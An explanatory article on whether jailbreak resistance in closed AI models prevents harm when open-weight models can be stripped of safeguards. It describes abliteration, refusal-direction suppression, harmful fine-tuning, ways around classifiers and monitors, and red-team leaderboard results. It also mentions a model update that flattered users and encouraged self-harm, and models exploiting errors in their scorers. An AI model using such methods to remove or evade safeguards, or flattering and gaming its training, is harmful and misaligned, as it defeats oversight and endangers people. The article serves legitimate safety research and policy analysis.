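# Does jailbreak resistance in closed AI models matter when open-weight models can be stripped of their safeguards?

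## Safeguards, jailbreaks and open weights

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer tried to block. The companies that sell access to the most capable models have worked hard to make jailbreaks difficult, largely because they fear that someone will use a model to develop a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. Other developers, and sometimes the same ones, publish capable models as files that anyone can download and cheaply strip of their safeguards. Critics conclude that hardening the closed models prevents little harm, since a person refused by one model can turn to another. Defenders reply that the closed models are more capable, and that the worst kinds of misuse need the extra capability.

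### What the weights are

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections in a network, which training adjusts repeatedly. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights can be copied with a download.

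The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's chat application or API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. The term "open-weight" is narrower than "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

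Not everyone can modify the largest open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that running or retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Closed models may not stay private either, since a thief who stole the weights could turn a closed model into something like an open one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft.

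### What refusal training changes

Models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they train on trillions of fragments of text (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Later stages shape what a model does with that knowledge. People rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give answers like those they rated well. Refusal training, which happens in these later stages, rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Developers often include disguised requests so that it learns to decline those too. Nothing in this process is designed to find and delete the hazardous facts the model has learned. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove even when developers try.

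A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research group FAR.AI therefore measure both compliance and knowledge. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the relevant science. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless. The toolkit also takes the model's answer from the probability it assigns to each option, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

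Suppose a hypothetical model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and answers 70% of the questions correctly, giving it a score of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. If removing its refusals raised compliance to 95% and left its knowledge unchanged, the score would rise to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the safety gap. The gap is a crude proxy, since answering multiple-choice questions well is far from producing a workable plan. Still, in the two model families they tested, it widened with model size, as one would expect if larger models know more and refusal training only hides that knowledge.

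Research on how models work internally supports the same conclusion. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to one direction in a model's internal activity, roughly a single pattern whose strength tracks whether the model will refuse. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests refused far fewer when the researchers suppressed this pattern, and they refused harmless requests when the researchers added it.

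Later research has complicated this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work that separates a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal for refusing. A jailbreak can apparently switch off the refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place.

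The exception is knowledge that a model never learned. If a developer filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data, later users have nothing to uncover, although they can still give the model the missing documents.

### The layers around a closed model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers of closed models use several at once, expecting that someone trying to misuse the model who gets past one will run into another. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a good example because the company has described its safeguards at length and had to use nearly all of them within a few weeks.

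Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service passed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad enough to flag many requests that were probably innocent, and reported that they flagged something in fewer than 5% of sessions.

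Developers can also monitor how customers use a model, ban accounts that misuse it, and give more access to some customers after checking who they are. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests. It also offers the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted defenders under the name Mythos 5. OpenAI has described a similar combination of safeguards for its Astra model, with refusal training, monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and tighter limits on who gets the most advanced cyber abilities.

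Finally, the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it after launch. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it disabled both models for every customer. It then trained a new classifier, which by its own account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return on July 1. A developer can also loosen safeguards that block too much. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had retrained its biology classifier because the launch version had blocked a great many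 ordinary health questions. The retrained version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on control over access to the model, while refusal training stays in the model but is often easy to reverse.

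| Safeguard | Needs control of the weights or the service? | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | Only before release | Survives, though users can supply the missing information |
| Refusal training | Only before release | Stays in the file, but a holder of the file can undo it |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | The developer can publish them too; users can leave them off |
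| Account monitoring | Yes | The developer sees nothing of private copies |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Yes | Anyone can obtain the full model |
| Bans | Yes | No account exists to close |
| Patches | Yes | A safer version can follow, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Removing the download slows the spread and recalls nothing |

Some of these losses are partial. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still filter and log their requests, although someone intending misuse doesn't have to use a hosted service. Filters published alongside a model can also help, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits them with preventing accidents and stopping unsophisticated users. A developer also keeps every control until it publishes the weights. Z.AI, for instance, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3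 model first, then widened access, and published the full weights last.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, with over 3 million downloads a month. This is why so much research on open models concerns tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

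### Three ways past a safeguard

A jailbreak changes what the user sends, not the model itself. Closed and open-weight models are both vulnerable. Jailbreaks differ greatly in reach. In Anthropic's grading, minor ones unlock requests that the classifiers block only out of caution, while narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour. The serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks.

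Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights, by training the model further until it stops refusing or gains a harmful skill. (Fine-tuning is the general word for extra training after the main run, and most of it is innocent. Casper and colleagues note that even innocent fine-tuning can wear safeguards down by accident.)

Abliteration builds on the discovery of refusal directions and changes a model's weights without ordinary retraining. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defines it as a direct edit that removes a model's ability to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it took less computation than fine-tuning and did less damage to ordinary answers. An open-weight model that has lost its refusals through abliteration or fine-tuning is called a stripped model.

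Closed models can also face attacks on their weights, although Dombrowski and colleagues treat these as a problem for open-weight models alone. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Casper and colleagues point out that several published fine-tuning attacks used such interfaces. But these developers still run the service, so they can monitor training jobs and stop offering fine-tuning, whereas a developer can do neither once someone has the weights on their own machine.

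### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer has decided, for reasons of its own, that its models must never explain how to make marmalade.

A user of the closed service asks for the recipe. The input classifier flags a word in the request, and a weaker model gives a vague answer instead. The user rewords the request and gets it past the classifier, but the main model declines. The user then tries a jailbreak, a cleverer wording that gets the model to start answering, but the output classifier cuts the answer off partway through. If all these layers fail, the user gets the recipe, but the exchange is still in the logs. Staff may find it, ban the account and retrain the classifier, after which the same wording may well stop working for everybody.

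Another user downloads an open-weight model and asks it the same thing. The model refuses because the downloaded weights include its refusal training. But nobody monitors the requests, so this user can keep trying rewordings, and one that works will keep working on that copy for as long as the copy exists.

A stripped model will answer a harmful request the first time a user asks. The user doesn't need to know anything about fine-tuning or abliteration, because one skilled person can strip a model and upload it for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

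The answer a user gets is only as good as the model. If the pretraining data contained nothing about marmalade, a stripped model will still answer, but it will lack the information needed and may give a wrong recipe with great confidence. If it is older or weaker than the closed model, the recipe may be poor. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. All three users could also have found a recipe in a cookbook.

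### Severe misuse and uplift

The dispute concerns severe misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI for mass-casualty weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A model that writes a racist joke or helps with a petty fraud has also failed its safeguards, but the dispute is not about such failures. Tests often mix requests for severe and minor misuse, so a jailbreak rate means little unless one knows which kind it counts. Dombrowski and colleagues found that existing sets of harmful requests leaned towards common crime, so they wrote their own, with 283 questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks.

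The cookbook matters because of uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of causing harm compared with not having the model. Researchers can estimate it by giving some people a model and others only, say, the internet, and comparing how well they do at a task. A draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows how much the result depends on what other tools are available. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

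Anthropic argued the same way about the Amazon report, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company was defending its own product, but the reasoning is sound. If other available tools give equal help, blocking that help in one place prevents little. People who doubt that hardening closed models achieves much reason the same way. Applying this comparison to a model's release gives the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose.

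Substitution means switching from a well-guarded model to a less guarded one in order to misuse it. If an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards offers all the help an attack needs, the attacker loses little by switching, and better classifiers on a closed service will hardly change the outcome. If the stripped model offers less help than the attack needs, the amount of severe misuse that is possible depends on the closed service's safeguards. The model or route that determines how much severe misuse is possible is called the binding case, and it may differ between a cyberattack and a biological weapon.

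## The argument that closed-model jailbreak resistance prevents little harm

The critics' argument has three premises.

1. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models.
2. The resulting stripped models are capable enough for severe misuse.
3. People who intend severe misuse will switch to stripped models when closed models become too hard to jailbreak.

Therefore, making closed models harder to jailbreak prevents little harm.

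Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives one of the clearest versions of this argument. Rescorla grants that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but thinks sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, which are already powerful enough for many attacks. Rescorla therefore argues that nobody can stop well-funded attackers from using AI, and that governments should concentrate on limiting the consequences, for instance by securing software and restricting the materials for chemical and biological weapons. Rescorla concedes that attackers who have to use open-weight models need their own computing hardware and get results "slightly behind" those of the best closed models. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how slight this difference is, and for which attacks.

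*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, applies similar reasoning to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's defences against misuse include training models to behave well, blocking dangerous answers with classifiers, and keeping dangerous people away from powerful models. The post's author argues that none of these works against someone who has downloaded the weights, and complains that Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay never mentions open models. The author does not oppose open models, and wants people to look for alternatives to regulating them while there is still time.

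### How each premise could turn out false

The claim that safeguards can be removed cheaply would be false if people with a plausible attacker's budget tried hard to strip the most capable open-weight models and failed, or succeeded only by ruining the abilities they wanted. That test is hard for defenders to pass because an attacker needs only one suitable model and old copies keep working. Even if most developers protected their models, attackers could use one that wasn't protected. As Rescorla points out, better protection in future models would do nothing about stripped versions of current ones. It could only keep attackers from abilities that no earlier open-weight model had.

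In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley (2026) judges that people can probably strip the safeguards from every open-weight model. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, also complains that no major laboratory has shown publicly whether its newest and largest open-weight models resist this, although a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

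To refute the claim about capability, researchers would have to show that the best stripped models add little to what an attacker can already do with a search engine and ordinary software. They would need to measure how much the models help on realistic tasks, because a model that is willing to answer may still be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. This finding makes the claim plausible but doesn't settle it.

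Evidence about models can't establish on its own that people who fail to jailbreak a closed model will switch to an open-weight one, because that also depends on how people behave. The claim would be false if most of them gave up, kept trying the same service, or lacked the means to run a large model themselves. Hadley expects terrorists to switch. Sceptics of AI-assisted terrorism have argued that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts this but argues that a stripped model on private hardware is such a tool, and that it also appeals to them because it involves no account, no logs and no provider who can cut off access.

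This applies less well to the largest models. One with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) will not run on a home computer. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone with the hardware could run a stripped copy and open it to anyone with an account. That is true, but customers would once again be sending their requests to an operator who could read them. A would-be attacker who wants privacy may therefore have to use a smaller, less capable model.

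### Capable enough and equally capable

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A stripped model can be capable enough for severe misuse and still be much less useful than a closed model. If a stripped model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success and a closed model gives a 5% chance, both are dangerous, but moving attackers from the closed model to the stripped one would prevent more than half of their successful attacks.

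The critics need a stronger premise, that the best open-weight model stripped of its safeguards is about as useful as the best closed model for the attack in question. This is plausible for tasks where extra capability soon stops helping. Once a model can write a convincing phishing email, for example, a more capable model can't make the email much more convincing. The premise is less plausible for long attacks with many difficult steps, where a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. The argument may therefore succeed for some kinds of misuse and fail for others, even with the same two models.

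### A simple model of harm prevented

A short formula shows how much depends on the difference between the two models:

harm prevented = misusers priced out of jailbreaking × (success rate with the closed model − success rate with the best stripped model) × harm per success

Safeguards stop someone from jailbreaking a closed model when doing so takes more time, money or skill than that person has. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people want to misuse a closed model, and better safeguards stop 60 of them. All 60 switch to the best stripped model. Each attacker has a 5% chance of success with the closed model and a 2% chance with the stripped one.

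Before the safeguards improved, the expected number of successful attacks was 100 × 0.05 = 5. Afterwards, the 40 people who can still jailbreak the closed model account for 40 × 0.05 = 2 successes, and the 60 who switched account for 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. The expected total falls from 5 to 3.2, so the improvement prevents 1.8 successful attacks.

If the 60 had no open-weight model or other alternative to use, the same safeguards would have prevented 3.0. The stripped model has cancelled 40% of that benefit because its success rate is 40% of the closed model's. If the two success rates were equal, it would cancel all of the benefit, however much the classifiers improved.

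The formula leaves out several things that could move the answer in either direction.

| Invented case, with 60 people priced out | Their success rate with the closed model | Their average success rate afterwards | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model exists | 5% | 0% | 3.0 |
| The stripped model is weaker | 5% | 2% | 1.8 |
| The stripped model is equally good | 5% | 5% | 0 |
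| The stripped model is weaker, and half of the 60 give up | 5% | 1% | 2.4 |
| The stripped model is weaker, and the 60 are the least skilled | 1% | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| The stripped model is weaker, and the closed service's staff catch 70% of jailbreakers in time | 1.5% | 2% | −0.3 |

Better safeguards may stop many people but prevent few attacks. The 60 people they stop are the worst at jailbreaking, and may also be the worst at everything else an attack requires. If those 60 had only a 1% chance each of succeeding, the other 40 must have had an 11% chance each to bring the expected total to 5 successful attacks, and those 40 are still using the closed model.

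The number in the last row is negative because attackers who switch to a private copy escape the developer's monitoring. Driving jailbreakers away could make things slightly worse, but only if the developer's staff are unusually good at catching them and the attackers don't know it, since attackers who did know would already have left.

The harm done by each successful attack may also differ. Suppose both models gave a 5% chance of success, but successful attacks planned with the closed model did twice the damage. The safeguards would not reduce the number of successful attacks, but they would still prevent as much harm as three successful attacks planned with the stripped model would cause (60 × 0.05 × (2 − 1) = 3). For mass-casualty weapons, where the worst outcomes account for much of the expected harm, the difference in damage could matter more than the success rate.

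Finally, a developer deters someone from misusing a closed model only if it closes every easy way around the model's safeguards. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), researchers at FAR.AI fine-tuned closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to comply with most harmful requests. Better resistance to jailbreaks in the chat service would not have stopped anyone who used fine-tuning instead.

### The 2023 exchange over misuse through a service

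The condition that closed models must be more dangerous than open ones goes back to at least 2023, when Aidan O'Gara published *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Much of the earlier discussion there had been about whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems could withstand attack. O'Gara (2023) argued that resistance to attack also matters because people might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and gave biological terrorism as the most compelling example.

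O'Gara doubted that the problem would be solved quickly. One published attack had made GPT-4 misbehave in 46.9% of attempts, and a decade of research on similar problems in image recognition had produced mostly defences that other researchers soon broke. But O'Gara thought imperfect defences were still worth having. An attacker with unlimited resources could train a dangerous model from scratch, but real attackers have limits, and some will give up when an attack becomes harder.

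Most of the present dispute already appears in the post's caveats. Jailbreak resistance can't stop anyone from fine-tuning an open model, so it "mainly matters insofar as closed source models are more dangerous". It also matters only if malicious people can query the closed models. O'Gara expected both conditions to hold for the next few years. In terms of the formula, O'Gara assumed that the closed model's success rate would stay above the stripped model's, but did not estimate the difference.

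The longest reply was sceptical for a different reason. Its writer thought developers could manage misuse through an API without making models harder to jailbreak than they were in 2023. He or she later expanded the comment into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. The plan for biology was to remove hazardous material from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who had proved their identity. Several automated systems would monitor that model, people would review the most suspicious requests, and the company would ban would-be terrorists and report them to the police.

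Under this plan, the company can catch most attackers even if its monitors miss most requests. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers from the model and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time. This calculation is valid only if each request has an independent chance of being caught and attackers can't keep testing the monitors until they find a wording that works. If one jailbreak gets past the monitors every time, an attacker who needs 100 answers is little more likely to be caught than one who needs a single answer.

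O'Gara accepted much of the plan but replied that automated monitors are themselves models that people can fool. On this account, jailbreak resistance helps make monitoring affordable, because without reliable monitors people would have to read far more requests. O'Gara estimated that paying someone $5 an hour to read everything a typical ChatGPT subscriber sends would cost $6.25 a month, out of a $20 subscription. Monitors that could reliably dismiss 99% of requests as harmless would cut that cost by 99%.

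Neither side claimed that any of this would work on public weights. Redwood's post says that its methods "don't help at all" with catastrophic misuse of open-source models, and suggests that developers should not publish models that make biological weapons much easier to build until other defences are strong enough. A commenter objected that the plan also left out stolen weights. The sceptic agreed, and distinguished misuse through an API from both weight theft and misuse when weights are widely available. The critics argue that these problems are connected, because even if a company completely stops misuse of its own service, the people it blocked may switch to another model.

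### The reply of December 2024

A year later, *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper on LessWrong, reported the argument as a standard objection and rejected it. As the paper described the objection, work on making models refuse malicious instructions is futile because people can tamper with safeguards. The paper called this reasoning flawed because research on tamper resistance may make safeguards harder to remove. It mentioned two methods: TAR, which aims to keep refusals in place during fine-tuning, and ReFAT, which spreads the refusal mechanism across the model's parameters so that it is more difficult to cut out.

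This reply disputes only the claim that removing safeguards is cheap. That is a reasonable premise to dispute, since the argument fails if nobody can strip the safeguards from a capable model. But the writers had promising experiments rather than a working defence, and said they had written the paper in a day. When a reader warned that policymakers might take "promising" to mean that safeguards would be ready in time, the writers agreed that nobody yet knew whether they would. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, cautioned against relying too much on such methods in their current state.

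Another reader found it strange to imagine that developers' rules would survive in an open-weight agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps), since its owner can change its weights, rewrite the software around it, and let it look up whatever the developers left out of the training data. But tamper resistance can be useful without surviving everything. A safeguard that costs $1 million to remove would still stop most attackers, unless someone else paid to remove it and published the resulting model.

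The paper also does not settle whether jailbreak resistance in closed models matters. If tamper resistance fails, so does the paper's reply to the futility argument, but a closed model's jailbreak resistance could still prevent harm if the model is far enough ahead of open-weight models.

### Defending somewhere other than the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion without relying on open weights. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email may be an ordinary email with a link in it, and the model isn't given the link's destination. A model that refused to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. They therefore want most defences to operate where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of malicious websites do.

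If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a perfect defence against jailbreaks would still miss a lot of misuse, because the attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak. They do see an advantage in closed models. A developer's staff can review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that their claim is too sweeping and that intervening at the level of the model sometimes makes sense. This seems to make more sense for requests that plainly concern a weapon than for requests for emails, although Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that most of the questions someone would ask while developing a biological weapon are ordinary questions about biology.

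Their view supports a policy of resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, and calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Someone can support resilience and still want closed models to resist jailbreaks. The two conflict mainly when they compete for money and attention, or when people treat one as a substitute for the other.

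Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has given a more unusual reason to worry less about open models. In an exchange quoted in the LessWrong post of February 2026, he suggests that by the time someone publishes a truly dangerous model, governments may have far stronger closed systems that can find terrorists or limit the damage they do. The post replies that this would require surveillance on a scale that few AI leaders support, and that the danger from open models may arrive first. Systems that could catch people using stripped models could presumably also catch people who had jailbroken closed ones, so Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to worry less about both and does not specifically support jailbreak resistance.

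### Three meanings of progress

People who say developers have made progress on jailbreaks may mean that developers have a better technique, that less harm is happening now, or that developers have a method ready for later. The critics' argument is a direct objection only to the claim that less harm is happening now.

A technique is better if attacks that used to work now fail or take more effort. Suppose a new classifier raises the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from 10 hours to 1,000. That is an improvement whatever models people can download elsewhere, and skilled attackers can verify it without knowing anything about open weights. The formula may still give zero for the harm prevented, because the result also depends on which model the attackers turn to next.

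The argument for having a method ready predates this dispute. More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, urged researchers to start early on safety problems, including defence against deliberate attacks. They cited an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the most safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They also considered time a necessary test. Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, for example, passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. They argued that regulators could set higher standards if researchers already had solutions to offer.

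Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated both sides of the present dispute in their paper. They suggested that developers might be able to defend a model in practice if they kept its weights private and attackers could only send it queries. They also warned that hacking might become much easier if people could fine-tune the most advanced models for it.

A jailbreak defense developed now for later use will prevent much misuse only if stripped open-weight models become less useful than closed ones for some serious attacks. That could happen if closed models pull ahead on a dangerous ability, or if developers stop publishing the weights of their most capable models. Otherwise the defense will do little later, as it does now, because attackers can use stripped models instead. The critics' argument can therefore weaken the case for preparation only if they also predict that stripped models will remain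 as useful as closed ones for serious attacks.

Robustness also has a use unrelated to misuse. Developers often train one model with scores from another, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the model in training has an incentive to exploit any errors in the scoring. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, rates popular plans for aligning AI by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit a helper model such as a scorer, and finds the risk high for many of them. Open-weight models don't weaken this case, since a system in training can't switch to a different scorer. It is less certain how much work on jailbreaks helps. Training a classifier against clever attacks might carry over to training a scorer, but account bans and identity checks would not.

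## How hard the best closed models are to jailbreak

Some developers have made their closed models much harder to jailbreak, especially for questions about biological weapons. Nobody has shown that a model can resist every attack, and in July 2026 testers could still jailbreak the flagship models of two large companies for less than $300 each. The size of the improvement depends on what counts as a jailbreak and who is attacking.

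### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Getting one harmful answer out of a model is still fairly easy if enough people try. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 26 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in 12 days, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded.

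Building a weapon would take a long series of answers, so a single successful jailbreak wouldn't help much. Gray Swan estimates that one attempt has a 2.9% chance of getting OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help with biological weapons. Someone who needed 100 answers, and had to start over for each one, would make about 3,400 attempts on average, all of them on OpenAI's servers. Someone with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 100. This is why evaluators mostly ask how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

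Organizations disagree on how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic gives its testers eight questions about weapons and looks for one method that gets detailed answers to all eight. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The effort a jailbreak takes is also hard to measure. Some teams count the hours an expert spends, which depend heavily on the expert. Others estimate what an attacker would pay for queries, which leaves out the effort of acquiring the skill.

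### From minutes to hours

The best-known figures on how long experts take to jailbreak a model come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its red team, led by Xander Davies, attacks models to find their weaknesses. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold and notes that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

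Davies thinks the large gains in jailbreak resistance came from companies that spent money on the problem, by adding classifiers or training specifically against attacks. Davies doubts that much of the improvement came from models getting smarter and recognizing the trick. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

Companies have spent that money unevenly. The red team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. So a company's announcement of record robustness and an outrageous chatbot answer posted online the next day may both be genuine.

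More recent figures don't show another 40-fold jump. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures are for different models and perhaps different kinds of request, so they can't show that progress has stalled. Attackers have also improved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so seven hours of expert work in 2026 may be a much stronger attack than seven hours was a year earlier.

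### What classifiers added

Much of the improvement at Anthropic comes from constitutional classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The system introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) made the model about 23% more expensive to run and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, enough to annoy many customers of a large service.

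*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic improved on this. The older system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer, so attackers could craft exchanges in which each half looked innocent. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. To save money, it then added a very cheap first check, which examines the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost about a fortieth as much to run as the first classifier that read both halves together.

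Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. They found four universal jailbreaks for the older system, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one for the newer classifier that reads both halves, which took 100 hours. That looks like a big improvement, but the newer figure comes from a single jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also counted less complete successes, which answered more than five of the eight questions. Testers had 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against the newer one. At the older rate, they would have had about four against the newer system, so luck could explain a good part of the difference.

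The evidence for the final version is better. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. An intermediate version had also survived the paid testing, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean record in a bounty programme therefore doesn't rule out jailbreaks by people who didn't take part.

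Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic have since made the same point with the UK institute's automated attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and that the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Developing such an attack would take considerable resources, but a well-funded group could apparently get past these defences in early 2026 and use the models at nearly full ability.

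### The AI Security Leaderboard

Companies usually test their own models in their own way, so the results are hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

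They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests state a harmful purpose. The others, which outside experts reviewed, are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking. FAR.AI drafted many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It had other open-weight models rate them because closed models often refused, an example of the substitution that critics of closed-model safeguards describe.

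Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half. They then applied the same threshold to 24 new requests. They tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75%. An attack worked on a request only if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic, and covered at least half of the harmful points on a checklist.

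| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of one, outside biology | Estimated cost of one, in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102–$206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

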